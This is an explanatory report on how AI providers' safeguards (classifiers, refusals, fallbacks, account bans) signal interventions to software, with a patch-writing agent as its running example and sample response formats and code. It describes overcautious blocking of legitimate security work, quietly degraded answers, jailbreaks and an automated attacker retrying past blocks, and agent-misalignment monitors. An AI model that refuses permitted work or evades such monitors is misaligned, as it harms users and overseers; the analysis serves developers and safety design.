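# Predictability of Safety Interventions for Software Built on AI Models

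## How a safety intervention reaches an application

Much of the software that uses artificial intelligence relies on a model that another company, the provider, runs on its own computers. The software sends text to the model over the internet and uses the reply. It does this through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program requests something from another. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models this way, OpenAI to its GPT models and Google to its Gemini models. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure.

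Providers run safeguards on this traffic because a model that helps with ordinary work could also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. A safety intervention is any action by those safeguards that changes what a request returns: a refusal, a block, a delay, a switch to another model, a weakened answer or a loss of access. A person in a chat window can read the message and rephrase the question, but a program can respond only in ways its developer planned for. How well an application handles interventions therefore depends on how well its developer can predict them, test for them beforehand and detect them when they happen.

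### From request to answer

A request is mostly text. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents the model needs, and a list of tools the program can run for the model, such as a file search or a test runner. The server returns a numeric status code (200 means success, 400 means that the server rejected the request), the model's text, and a stop reason, which records why the model stopped generating. If the program requests streaming, the text arrives in pieces as the model generates it. An agent is a program that gives the model some control over this exchange. The model picks a tool, the program runs it and sends back the result, and the loop repeats until the task is complete.

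A company might use an agent to keep its code patched. Every night, the agent downloads new security advisories, which are public notices of software flaws. When an advisory concerns a library the company uses, the agent sends the advisory and the affected source files to a model, and asks for a patch and a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The agent then runs the test and shows the patch to an engineer.

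This is routine maintenance, and providers mean to allow it. In a post on the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models for general use, Anthropic lists fixing already identified vulnerabilities and managing patches as benign. But the same post describes a "safety margin" of harmless requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow but blocks out of caution. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked.

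The patching agent's requests may not look clearly safe. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes the flaw. Anthropic gives this as its reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits. The agent works with both, reading the report and writing the patch. Its test is even closer to an exploit, because it has to try to trigger the flaw to show that the flaw is gone, and a short program that triggers a flaw is roughly a proof-of-concept exploit. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release of that model, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, refuses to create such exploits. OpenAI had reason to be strict, because the model was its first to reach the cyber capability level it rates Critical, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

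### One request, layer by layer

Suppose that tonight's advisory concerns a library for reading image files, and that it includes ten lines of code that make the library crash.

A safety classifier, a separate model that flags inputs or outputs that seem to fall in a restricted area, may process a request before the main model does. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its classifiers as prompted or specially trained Claude models, several of which can run at once, each looking for one kind of harm. On the Fable models, they run on every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they also cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that nobody at the company typed can trigger a block. The classifiers would therefore check the ten lines of crash code that the patching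 agent reads, even though a stranger wrote them.

How much of this a developer controls varies by provider. Google's *Safety settings* describes adjustable filters for categories such as hate speech and dangerous content, all off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models. These filters act on the probability that a text is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a separate set of protections, which covers cyberattacks, is always on, and developers cannot modify it. The patching agent's developer therefore has little influence, through these settings, over the protections most likely to affect the agent.

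When a request is flagged, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt while the request is in progress instead of blocking it. Anthropic calls this response steering and says it can be used for suspected spam and malware. The model then answers a prompt that combines the developer's text with Anthropic's.

The model itself is the next stage, and training has already shaped what it will do. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes teaching models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, with automated classifiers as an additional layer. Filters act as a barrier and, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, "don't directly influence the model's behavior". A trained refusal, however, is part of the model's behaviour and comes out as text like any other output.

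It can be hard for a developer to tell whether a content filter or the model itself has refused a request. On a Microsoft forum in August 2025, a developer who had switched off Azure's content filters asked why the model still apologised and declined. Jha (2025), a moderator there, inferred that the model itself was probably refusing.

If the model starts on the patch, classifiers may also check its output. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that checks both the prompt and the answer. When the answer is streamed, the system lets text through until it detects something in a filtered category. The patching agent might therefore receive a sound explanation of the flaw and half a test before the output stops.

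A provider can also pass the request to a different model. When Fable's classifiers flag offensive cyber techniques, the substitute is usually Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic's own apps switch automatically, but a program that uses the API gets a refusal unless its developer has opted in to a fallback, which reruns the refused request on another model. By contrast, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI sent flagged requests from Codex, its coding agent, to GPT-5.2 by default, and that repeated flags could send all of an account's requests there.

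That last measure belongs to a layer that assesses the customer rather than the single request. Under the process OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. For cyber work, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that access may be temporarily revoked and that legitimate defensive work may occasionally trigger the checks. A developer can attach an identifier for each end user so that OpenAI can cut off one person. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. The patching agent runs by itself at night, so it has no obvious end user to identify. If it shares an account and a model with the company's customer-service bot, a week of advisories that keep triggering the checks could cut off the bot too.

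Account measures can also loosen safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives vetted security teams fewer interruptions. Teams don't need to enrol to patch known issues, but they may need to enrol to validate exploits. The agent's test falls somewhere between these two tasks. Anthropic tells approved users that they may still be refused or blocked on work their tier allows.

### What the program receives

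All of these layers can signal an intervention only through the status code, text and stop reason, and they do so inconsistently. Across providers, interventions take at least seven forms. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three for Anthropic's API alone: a marked response when a classifier intervenes, an error when the input fails validation, and standard text when the model itself declines.

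| Form | What arrives | Documented by |
|---|---|---|
| Apology in prose | An ordinary answer whose text declines the task | Anthropic, Jha |
| Marked refusal | A successful response with a stop reason that signals a refusal | Anthropic |
| Error | A failed request with a code | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Delay | Nothing for a while, then the full answer or no answer | OpenAI |
| Stream cut off midway | Partial text, then a stop reason or an error | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
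| Answer from another model | A normal answer with a different model's name attached | Vaughan, Anthropic |
| Weaker answer | A normal answer, vaguer or more cautious, with no mark | Anthropic (on added instructions) |

Companies can report the same safety intervention in different ways. When a filter catches a model's output, Google returns an error, while Microsoft returns a success code and a note in the stop reason. Anthropic also treats a classifier's refusal as a success, and warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. In a batch job, where a program submits many requests at once and collects the results later, a refused request is listed as "succeeded".

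When a model refuses partway through a streamed response, Anthropic advises developers to discard the text that came before the refusal. But a program that saves text as it arrives may already have written half a test to disk.

OpenAI may hold back a stream while it runs further checks. Until the text starts or the request stops, the program has no obvious way to tell this delay from a slow server. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

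Prose refusals and weakened answers are the hardest forms to detect because the only evidence is in the wording. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied how three models from 2024 responded to students defending computer networks in a competition. They searched the responses for typical phrases and sorted the matches into hard refusals ("I can't help with that"), soft refusals that explain or deflect, and "degraded assistance", meaning generic guidance that avoids anything the reader could act on. A developer could run the same kind of search, but phrase lists are brittle, and a patch that is worse than the model could have written contains no phrase to search for.

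### Four properties of predictability

When developers complain that safeguards are unpredictable, they may mean any of four things:

- Repeatability: the same request gets the same decision every time.
- Visibility: the program can tell that a safeguard acted.
- Explanation: the program can tell why.
- Stability: when safeguards change, the change comes with notice.

A system can have some of these and lack others. For example, if Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the response includes an error message about the failure. The outcome is visible and explained, but the same prompt that failed an hour ago now succeeds.

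The same request can also be treated differently for different customers. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes filters that the company may temporarily make more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the factors used by safeguards on newer models. OpenAI's checks can depend on a customer's contract, because the company runs cyber checks on individual requests from organisations whose data it does not retain, in addition to the account-level limits that apply to everyone. A test that passes on a developer's own account may therefore reveal little about what will happen on a customer's. Randomness in how models generate text can also change a decision, even when the account and policy stay the same.

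An application may be able to detect a refusal without being able to determine its cause. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a marked refusal normally names a policy area, but some refusals map to no named area, and the field is then never filled in. The patching agent could detect that a safeguard had stopped it but could not determine whether the cause was the crash code, the test or something else. A soft refusal in prose may give a human reader detailed reasons, but the program stores the text as a patch and continues.

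Providers can change a safeguard without warning, even if it is visible and explained. OpenAI reserves the right to change its enforcement criteria as usage evolves or new models appear, and Anthropic says much the same about its cyber classifiers. When providers do announce a change, they may give few details. Anthropic's help page for the Fable models records that the biology classifier changed on August 6, 2026 on the company's own platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "to follow". The entry doesn't describe the change or include a date for those clouds. Until they are updated, a developer could send the same request to the same model through two sellers and encounter different versions of the safeguard.

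An intervention can also be stable without being visible. For example, a model that never changes might answer every advisory containing crash code with the same polite paragraph. Because this behaviour is repeatable, a developer can discover it by testing with such an advisory. Without that test, the developer will discover it only after a server has been left unpatched.

### Three positions

There are broadly three views on how to handle safety interventions. One is that providers should report every intervention in machine-readable form, so that software can distinguish a refusal from an answer and respond to it. Another is that providers must stay free to adjust their safeguards, sometimes without giving details or warning, because attackers can also use whatever information developers receive. The third is that developers should build applications that tolerate interventions, the way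 well-made software already tolerates dropped connections.

These are compatible up to a point, and a provider could report refusals clearly while changing its classifiers every week. Where they conflict, the disagreement is largely about facts:

- How much of the variation between runs is chance? No changelog can account for a decision that flips at random, so a high figure favours tolerant applications over better notices.
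- How often do safeguards stop legitimate work, and who pays for it? Provider discretion is easy to accept if the patching agent loses one request in ten thousand, and much harder if it loses one in ten.
- What happens further along a chain of agents when one step fails or quietly gets worse? Tolerance works only if something notices the failure before later steps build on it.
- Does a clear signal help attackers enough to justify hiding a safeguard from the developer? The safeguards on AI-development requests in Claude Fable 5 made this a live dispute, and the newsletter post Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls them the damaging part of that model's safety story.
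- Can a provider tie its safety behaviour to a fixed model version and log each change, when the classifiers around the model change on their own schedule?

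## The case for reporting every intervention in machine-readable form

Model APIs already report most ordinary outcomes in a form that a program can act on. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the possible stop reasons for Claude models, with an action for each. The program uses the answer if the model finished naturally, raises the limit or continues the response if the model reached the length limit, and runs the tool and returns the result if the model is calling one. Supporters of machine-readable reporting want a safeguard's decision to be a typed outcome too, meaning one value from a short published list in a fixed field. Developers could then write code for it before it happened.

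Without a machine-readable field that reports interventions, software can treat a refusal as an answer. Suppose a coding agent asks a model for a patch for a security advisory and a test to check it. The model writes a sound patch but answers the request for a test with a paragraph declining to write one. The response has status code 200 and the stop reason for a normal finish, so the agent saves the paragraph as a test and runs it. Because the paragraph isn't valid code, the test fails on the old code, as a good test would, but it also fails on the patched code. The agent concludes that the patch is wrong and asks for another, and it may repeat this for hours.

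The developer could search replies for apologies, as Campbell and colleagues did when they sorted refusals by typical phrases. A misread reply shifts a percentage slightly in a study, but it does more harm in a running program. The program can accept a refusal as an answer because the wording is unfamiliar, or throw away a good patch because the file it fixes contains the error message "I can't help with that". The usual wording of refusals may also change with the next model.

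Providers advise developers not to rely on wording. Anthropic attaches a written explanation to some refusals and recommends displaying it rather than parsing it, because its wording can change. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which covers a newer safeguard for agents, recommends matching the error code rather than the message. If a program can't safely parse the provider's explanation, it is even less likely to correctly parse a refusal that the model writes itself.

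A flag that reports only that a safeguard acted also reveals very little to an attacker, who can already see the refusal by reading the reply, whereas software needs the flag to detect it. Reasons and scores are more sensitive because they could help someone adjust a prompt until it gets past the safeguard. The case for reporting that a safeguard acted is therefore stronger than the case for reporting why.

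### Anthropic's signal, field by field

When a classifier declines a request to one of Anthropic's recent models, the response looks much like an answer. It has an HTTP status of 200, which is defensible because the server did process the request and may already have returned part of an answer.

The stop reason is `refusal`, and this is the value a program should test. Next to it is an object called `stop_details`, which is null for every other stop reason. Its own `type` field repeats the word `refusal`, and its `category` field names the policy area. Anthropic defines five:

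- `cyber`: the request could enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development.
- `bio`: it could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods.
- `frontier_llm`: it could help someone develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.
- `reasoning_extraction`: it asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer.
- `general_harms`: it falls under some other part of the usage policy.

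For every category except `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic warns that legitimate work can also trigger a refusal.

`reasoning_extraction` best illustrates why it is useful to report the reason for a refusal. Suppose the patching agent's developer adds a "reasoning" field to the model's required output format so that the engineer can see why the model chose each patch. Anthropic lists such a field as a common cause of these refusals, which can also be caused by wording in a system prompt or tool description. A developer who knew only that the model had refused would probably suspect the crash code, and might spend days rewording advisories. The category points to the output format instead, and the remedy is to ask for a short explanation of the patch. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for this category, so the developer has to change the prompt.

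The `explanation` field holds a sentence for human readers. Both `explanation` and `category` are null when a refusal doesn't match a named area, so a program needs a default way to handle refusals without a stated reason. For this reason, Anthropic advises developers not to branch on the category alone.

In a streamed response, Anthropic delivers `stop_details` with the stop reason, after any text the model has already produced. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's beta product for hosting agents, a refused turn can end with the stop reason `end_turn`, the usual value for a natural finish. In other refused turns, `stop_details` is null. A developer therefore has to check both the stop reason and `stop_details`, and treat the turn as refused if either contains the word `refusal`.

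Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its Claude 4 models had the same `refusal` stop reason but no `stop_details`, so a program could count its refusals but not sort them by reason. Developers also had to write their own messages for users. Anthropic promised there that future versions of the API would extend the stop reason to every type of refusal. It describes this consolidation as continuing, but it still lists the same three forms. In roughly a year, it has added reasons to the refusals that were already easy to detect and has not changed the refusals written in prose.

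### OpenAI's codes and fields

OpenAI reports interventions in several places. For cyber work, the main signal is an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which OpenAI returns when it has temporarily revoked access to a model after repeated suspicious activity. For organisations whose data OpenAI does not retain, the code can also mean that a check stopped a single request. In a streamed response, the error can arrive as an event after the text has started.

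For those organisations, one code covers two situations that call for different responses. If OpenAI has blocked a single request, the patching agent should set that advisory aside and continue with the next. If OpenAI has revoked access, every further request will fail, and the agent should stop and alert someone. The agent could find out which has happened by sending a harmless request to the same model, but this is clumsy because OpenAI already knows.

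OpenAI has been adding codes of this kind. An older version of its *Cancel a response* reference page, which includes the format of response errors, lists 18 codes. Most of them concern technical faults, such as an image that is too large, and the only one that mentions a policy is for images. A later beta version includes `bio_policy`, and the version that uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its example model adds a field for misalignment to the error object. These additions help developers who want typed outcomes, but a program written for the older list would not recognise the new codes. Any program that branches on a list of codes therefore needs a path for codes added after it was written.

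The misalignment field belongs with OpenAI's newer safeguard for agents, which checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly in consequential contexts, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. When a block occurs before streaming begins, OpenAI returns HTTP status 403 with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. The code comes with clear directions to stop the agent's further actions, avoid automatic retries, and have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an accurate error code may arrive only after a harmful action is complete, for example after a patching agent has deleted the wrong directory.

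OpenAI also reports these flags outside the response. A developer can register a web address to receive an alert whenever OpenAI's monitoring detects a possible problem. The alert contains only an identifier, which the developer's program uses to fetch the details. OpenAI's *Safety* defines four types of alert: potentially unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, and other. Another field, `request_paused`, records whether OpenAI managed to register a block, but does not confirm that the agent stopped. Some requests produce alerts without any automatic stop, so developers can learn that a safeguard flagged a request even when it did not intervene. The monitoring does not cover requests through Chat Completions, another of OpenAI's APIs.

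A response that arrives without an error can still contain signs of an intervention. OpenAI divides a message into parts, each typed as either ordinary text or `refusal`. A refusal part holds the model's explanation in free text. Anthropic's format has no separate type for the model's own refusals. When a filter cuts an answer short, OpenAI marks the response incomplete with the reason `content_filter`, but that field can't also record a category.

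Some developers struggle to diagnose failures because that category is missing. In the OpenAI forum thread *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a developer described a research agent, running on an OpenAI model in Azure, that returned incomplete responses because of the content filter. The agent worked for some inputs and failed for others. The developer saw nothing in the retrieved files that should have triggered a filter, and asked how to find the cause or at least log the intermediate results. An agent reads a lot of text that its developer has never seen, so a developer who knows only that a filter acted has a great deal to search through.

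Two other fields in OpenAI's format show that a typed report can cover more than refusals. When a model operates a computer by clicking and typing, its request for an action can include a list of pending safety checks, and the program sends back the ones its developer has acknowledged. This safeguard requires a decision, and the task then continues. The response also records which cyber access programme applied, either `standard` or one of two levels of approved access that OpenAI calls Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The patching agent's developer could save this value with every test result to see whether a passing test had run under looser rules than a customer's account would get.

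### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google reports interventions on its Gemini models differently depending on where a developer buys access. In the Gemini API's current format, a blocked request fails with HTTP status 400 and one of four codes. Google uses `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` only for blocked inputs, but `safety` can mean that a filter blocked either the input or the response. A blocked input and a blocked response need different fixes, since the developer controls the input but can influence the response only indirectly.

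Gemini on Google Cloud provides far more detail. If a filter blocks the prompt, a field called `promptFeedback` gives the reason, and Google says the response contains no candidate answers. If a filter blocks the answer, the response includes a candidate without content, and its `finishReason` field gives the cause. Google also returns ratings for each category of harm. In its example, a blocked answer has a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of 0.43 for dangerous content, but a probability score of only 0.11 for hate speech. A developer could use such scores to see which prompts come close to being blocked before any fail. However, Google returns no ratings while the adjustable filters are off, which is the default.

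The status code differs too. In *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer could not find the codes for blocked Gemini requests. A reply explained that the server returns 200 and puts the reason in the body. A program that followed this advice would look for refusals in successful responses, but if its developer moved it to the current Gemini API, the same refusals would arrive as errors.

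According to Microsoft, Azure returns HTTP status 400 for a filtered prompt. For a filtered answer, it returns a finish reason of `content_filter` and, if the program is not streaming, no content. Azure's responses can also include a severity level for each category, with separate fields for the prompt's results and the answer's. But on another page, about the default safety policies, Microsoft says that a blocked prompt or answer returns an error naming the category, so a careful developer would handle both forms for blocked answers. The forum developer's agent also ran on Azure, but apparently could not find this detail in the response format it used.

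Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from several companies through Bedrock. Customers can attach a guardrail, a set of content rules, to their requests. When a guardrail detects blocked content, the stop reason in the response becomes `guardrail_intervened`, as AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains. The details are in a separate trace, which the program receives only if its developer has turned tracing on. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* shows that the trace can include the guardrail's identifier and version, so a developer could see whether the rules had changed between two decisions.

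| Provider and interface | Where the signal appears | Names a reason? | Separates input from output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Messages API | Stop reason and `stop_details`, status 200 | Yes, five categories or null | No separate field; empty content means the refusal came before any output |
| OpenAI, cyber checks | Error code, possibly midstream | Broad area only | No |
| OpenAI, content filter | `incomplete_details` | No | No |
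| Google, Gemini API | Error code, status 400 | Yes, four codes | Partly; `safety` covers both |
| Google, Gemini on Google Cloud | `promptFeedback` or `finishReason` | Yes, with scores for adjustable filters | Yes |
| Microsoft, Azure | Status 400 for prompts, finish reason for answers | Yes, by category | Yes |
| AWS, Bedrock guardrails | Stop reason, status 200 not needed to detect it | In the trace, if turned on | Not in the stop reason |

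### The same refusal from two providers

Suppose the patching agent sends tonight's advisory, with its ten lines of crash code, and a classifier stops the request before the model has written anything. From Anthropic, the important parts of the response would look like this:

```json
{
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "category": "cyber",
    "explanation": "(a sentence for human readers)",
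    "type": "refusal"
  },
  "content": []
}
```

The agent needs a branch before it touches the content. In simplified Python:

```python
if reply.stop_reason == "refusal":
    area = reply.stop_details.category or "unnamed"
    hold_for_engineer(advisory, area)
elif reply.stop_reason == "end_turn":
    save_and_test(reply)
else:
    handle_other(reply)
```

Running `save_and_test` only after a normal finish matters more than the order. If that call were in the final `else`, the code would send unfinished text to the test runner for any stop reason Anthropic added later.

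At OpenAI, assume that the company has an agreement under which OpenAI does not retain its data, so the checks can stop a single request. The agent would receive an error instead of an answer:

```json
{
  "error": {
    "code": "cyber_policy",
    "message": "(a sentence for human readers)"
  }
}
```

This error can also interrupt a stream, so the agent has to keep the text in memory until the stream ends:

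```python
draft = []
try:
    for piece in stream_reply(advisory):
        draft.append(piece)
except ProviderError as err:
    draft.clear()
    if err.code == "cyber_policy":
        hold_for_engineer(advisory, "cyber")
    else:
        handle_other(err)
else:
    save_and_test(draft)
```

`stream_reply` is the developer's own function, which turns any error from OpenAI into a `ProviderError`, whether the error arrives at the start or partway through. The branch tests the error code and ignores the HTTP status, because OpenAI's documentation of `cyber_policy` does not specify one. The example omits two checks that the agent should make before `save_and_test` runs: that the response is not marked incomplete, and that no part of the message has the type `refusal`.

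Both branches end in the same call to `hold_for_engineer`, so the rest of the agent's code doesn't depend on which provider refused. The engineer finds the advisory in a queue the next morning, labeled "cyber". Trying another model first would take one more line in each branch. Once a refusal has a type, handling it is a small programming task, which is probably the best practical argument for the position.

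### Interventions that no field reports

All of these signals work best when a separate piece of software decides whether to intervene. Once a classifier or filter has flagged a request, the provider can report the result by filling in a field. Anthropic's response steering, which adds instructions to a developer's prompt, also follows from such a decision, so Anthropic could mark the answers it affects with existing technology.

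Delays should also be reported in machine-readable form. When OpenAI holds back a stream to run further checks, it suggests that developers show users a loading spinner, which doesn't help an agent running unattended. An event in the stream meaning "check in progress" would let the agent keep waiting during a check but give up if the server had stopped responding.

A model's own refusal is harder to report because no separate component has made a decision. According to Google's documentation for its Gemini image models, the response contains a specific reason if a filter blocks a prompt or an image. If the model itself declines, it usually returns a text reply with the finish reason `STOP`, the same value as for a successful answer. OpenAI's `refusal` part shows that a format can report these refusals separately, but some may still arrive as ordinary text, and a developer who relies only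 on the `refusal` part will miss them.

Some answers are only partly refusals. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a training method, introduced with GPT-5, for requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Older models were trained to either comply fully or refuse, based on the request. Safe-completion training instead grades the answer. It penalises violations of OpenAI's policies, more heavily when they are more serious, and rewards safe answers according to how helpful they are. A safe answer can be rewarded for doing what the user asked, or for declining informatively and offering safe alternatives.

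OpenAI gives the example of a question about the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. Its earlier model o3 treated the request as innocent and calculated the numbers. GPT-5 declined to give specific values, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the vendor or a circuit template without numbers. OpenAI found that models trained to respond this way were safer and more helpful than those trained to refuse, and that their mistakes were less severe.

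This result is awkward for anyone who wants typed outcomes, because a simple refusal field would report whether the model complied or refused, and the method works by giving up that choice. OpenAI describes no flag for a safe completion. A program would receive GPT-5's answer about the fireworks as a normal answer without the numbers.

The patching agent could get a similar response. If it asked for a test that triggers the flaw, the model might write one that opens a harmless image. The agent would catch this because the test would pass on the old code when it should fail. But the agent might also ask how an attacker could reach the flaw, so that the engineer can decide which patches are urgent. If the model left out the most serious route, the agent would have no rule to catch the omission. The engineer would read a confident but incomplete summary and might leave the patch until next week.

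A provider could try to flag partial answers. The flag would be useful even if it were sometimes wrong, but developers could not rely on it as they rely on `stop_reason`. OpenAI divides each message into typed parts, so one message could in principle contain a text part with the patch and a refusal part covering the test. However, the model would have to label its own omissions, and those labels could be wrong. A second model could compare each answer with the request, at extra cost, but it would have to distinguish answers that are vague because of safety training from answers that are vague because the first model has no more information.

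### Coarse categories and no common list

When a signal includes a reason, the reason is usually broad. `cyber` covers both a request for malware and a request to patch an image library. The label doesn't show whether the classifier reacted to the crash code, the source files or the request for a test, and Anthropic's fields don't identify the passage that triggered it. The developer can find out only by removing one piece at a time and resending the request. A category is enough to choose what the program does next, but often not enough to fix the prompt. `reasoning_extraction` is an exception because it describes a specific mistake.

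Categories also don't match across providers. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a label for cyber risks. Google's listed harm categories for Gemini on Google Cloud are hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, so a block on the crash code would presumably appear under a broader label, perhaps dangerous content or the catch-all `OTHER`. The categories covered by Microsoft's default policies include hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and prompt injection. A company that uses several providers has to translate their categories into its own terms, and some have no equivalent. Anthropic's `frontier_llm`, for example, concerns a restriction in Anthropic's own commercial terms.

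Providers do not appear to share a standard for refusal codes. The closest to a common format is Open Responses (2026), a published schema that follows the format of OpenAI's API. A common format helps because developers know where to look for an error or a stop reason, but it does not by itself determine which codes providers should use or what those codes mean.

Bedrock shows that a common format can leave out a model provider's stop reason. AWS's *converse* describes a single interface that lets developers write code once and use it with different models. The interface's nine stop reasons, listed in AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, include `guardrail_intervened` and `content_filtered` but not `refusal`. If a Claude model refused a request made through this interface, AWS would have to translate Anthropic's signal into one of the nine or pass it along in a separate field for model-specific details.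 A developer who reused the Anthropic branch above in a Bedrock program would be testing for a value that is not on the list.

Providers could make this easier without agreeing on a full set of policy categories. A program mainly needs four facts: whether a safeguard acted, whether it stopped one request or suspended the account, whether it reacted to the input or the output, and whether any text already received is safe to keep. Anthropic's stop reason provides the first for its classifiers, and Google Cloud and Azure already separate input from output. The patching agent could handle nearly every refusal correctly with those four facts.

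## The case for provider discretion over safeguards

A provider could report all four of these facts in every response and still change its classifiers overnight. The patching agent could detect that a safeguard had stopped tonight's advisory, but its developer could not have predicted this from last week's logs. Providers want to keep this freedom because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards, and because some misuse is visible only across many requests.

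### Changing threats

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, testers in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic also said in its launch post that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted the model because of a much narrower bypass that Amazon researchers had reported.

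Testing before a release can miss ways around a model's safeguards that are found afterwards, when far more people can look for them. If a provider had promised not to change its safeguards for three months and a weakness was discovered in that time, the provider would have to choose between leaving it unfixed and taking the model offline.

Some jailbreaks are more urgent than others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring them on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easily other people could find them. In the most severe cases, such as an ongoing attack on power grids or banks, Anthropic would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Few developers would want it to wait for a notice period. But if a jailbreak scores low on all four, a provider could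 probably safely announce a stricter classifier a few days before switching it on.

Providers also use this freedom to loosen safeguards. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, so it accepted safeguards that it knew were too broad and sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains how Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifier. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If Anthropic had committed to fixed safeguards at launch, developers would have had to keep the strictest version or wait longer for the model.

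Competition gives providers a reason to use their discretion well. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. However, customers can complain only about interventions they notice, and weakened answers are hard to notice, so competition does little to discourage them.

### Patterns across requests

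Suppose someone asks a model which machines are on a network, then what software they run, and then how to remotely encrypt the files on one of the machines. A system administrator could have a good reason for each request, but together the requests could also be the start of a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment.

An attacker can also keep trying. In one of Anthropic's internal evaluations, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and could restart or go back a step whenever a safeguard blocked it. If a provider judged every request alone, it would not take earlier failed attempts into account.

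A provider needs records to look for patterns. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, and uses the records to detect attacks that span many requests and to find false positives. Some customers dislike this, and Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

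Context doesn't always help a legitimate user. Every night the patching agent sends code that crashes software, and after a month its history might look like that of someone collecting exploits. A reviewer who read the whole history would see that a patch followed each piece of crash code, but a system that only counted flagged requests would record thirty flags. The case for judging patterns is stronger when the provider examines what the requests have in common than when it only counts them.

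### OpenAI's graduated enforcement

OpenAI acts on patterns in stages. A company could, for example, sell thousands of students a chemistry tutor built on GPT-5 and include a `safety_identifier` in each request. This is a stable code that stands for one student. OpenAI recommends making it by hashing the student's email address or username, so that the code doesn't reveal who the student is.

OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If one student seems to be breaking its rules, OpenAI may first hold back the streamed answer while it runs more checks. If the request passes, the student gets the answer late; otherwise, OpenAI stops the request before any text appears.

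When OpenAI is highly confident that a student has broken its rules, it blocks the student's identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with it returns an error. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. It also expects developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so a developer can't quietly give a wrongly blocked student a new identifier.

OpenAI also monitors the company's traffic as a whole. If that traffic repeatedly reaches high-risk thresholds, the company gets an error and a warning email, and usually has seven days to stop the high-risk requests before every student loses access to the tutor.

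Identifiers are optional, and they work only if the company uses them consistently. An identifier doesn't carry over between OpenAI's APIs or between sessions, so if the company adds image generation to its tutor, it has to send the same identifier there too. Even with identifiers, the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

OpenAI follows a similar process for cybersecurity. It revokes access temporarily and tells developers to contact support if they need it back "before the 7-day period ends". The week appears to be how long a developer goes without access, whereas in the GPT-5 process it is the time a company has to fix the problem before losing access. A week is a long time for an agent that patches servers every night. If the developer sends user identifiers, OpenAI can limit the loss of access to one user, after human review and warnings.

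OpenAI's guide doesn't give the risk thresholds or define "repeatedly", and OpenAI remains free to change its criteria. Leaving out the numbers makes sense because an attacker who knew them could stay just below. The warning partly makes up for this uncertainty, since the tutoring company doesn't need to know the threshold if it reliably gets an email and a week to respond.

Anthropic added similar tools in October 2026, when it launched user profiles, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). User profiles let a company that resells access identify the end customer behind each request, and Anthropic can then restrict that customer alone. The reseller can read the customer's status in a field called `enforcement_status`, and can request access to a beta feature that alerts its software when a restriction starts or ends. The reseller can therefore find out that Anthropic has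 restricted a customer without being told which rule or threshold led to the decision.

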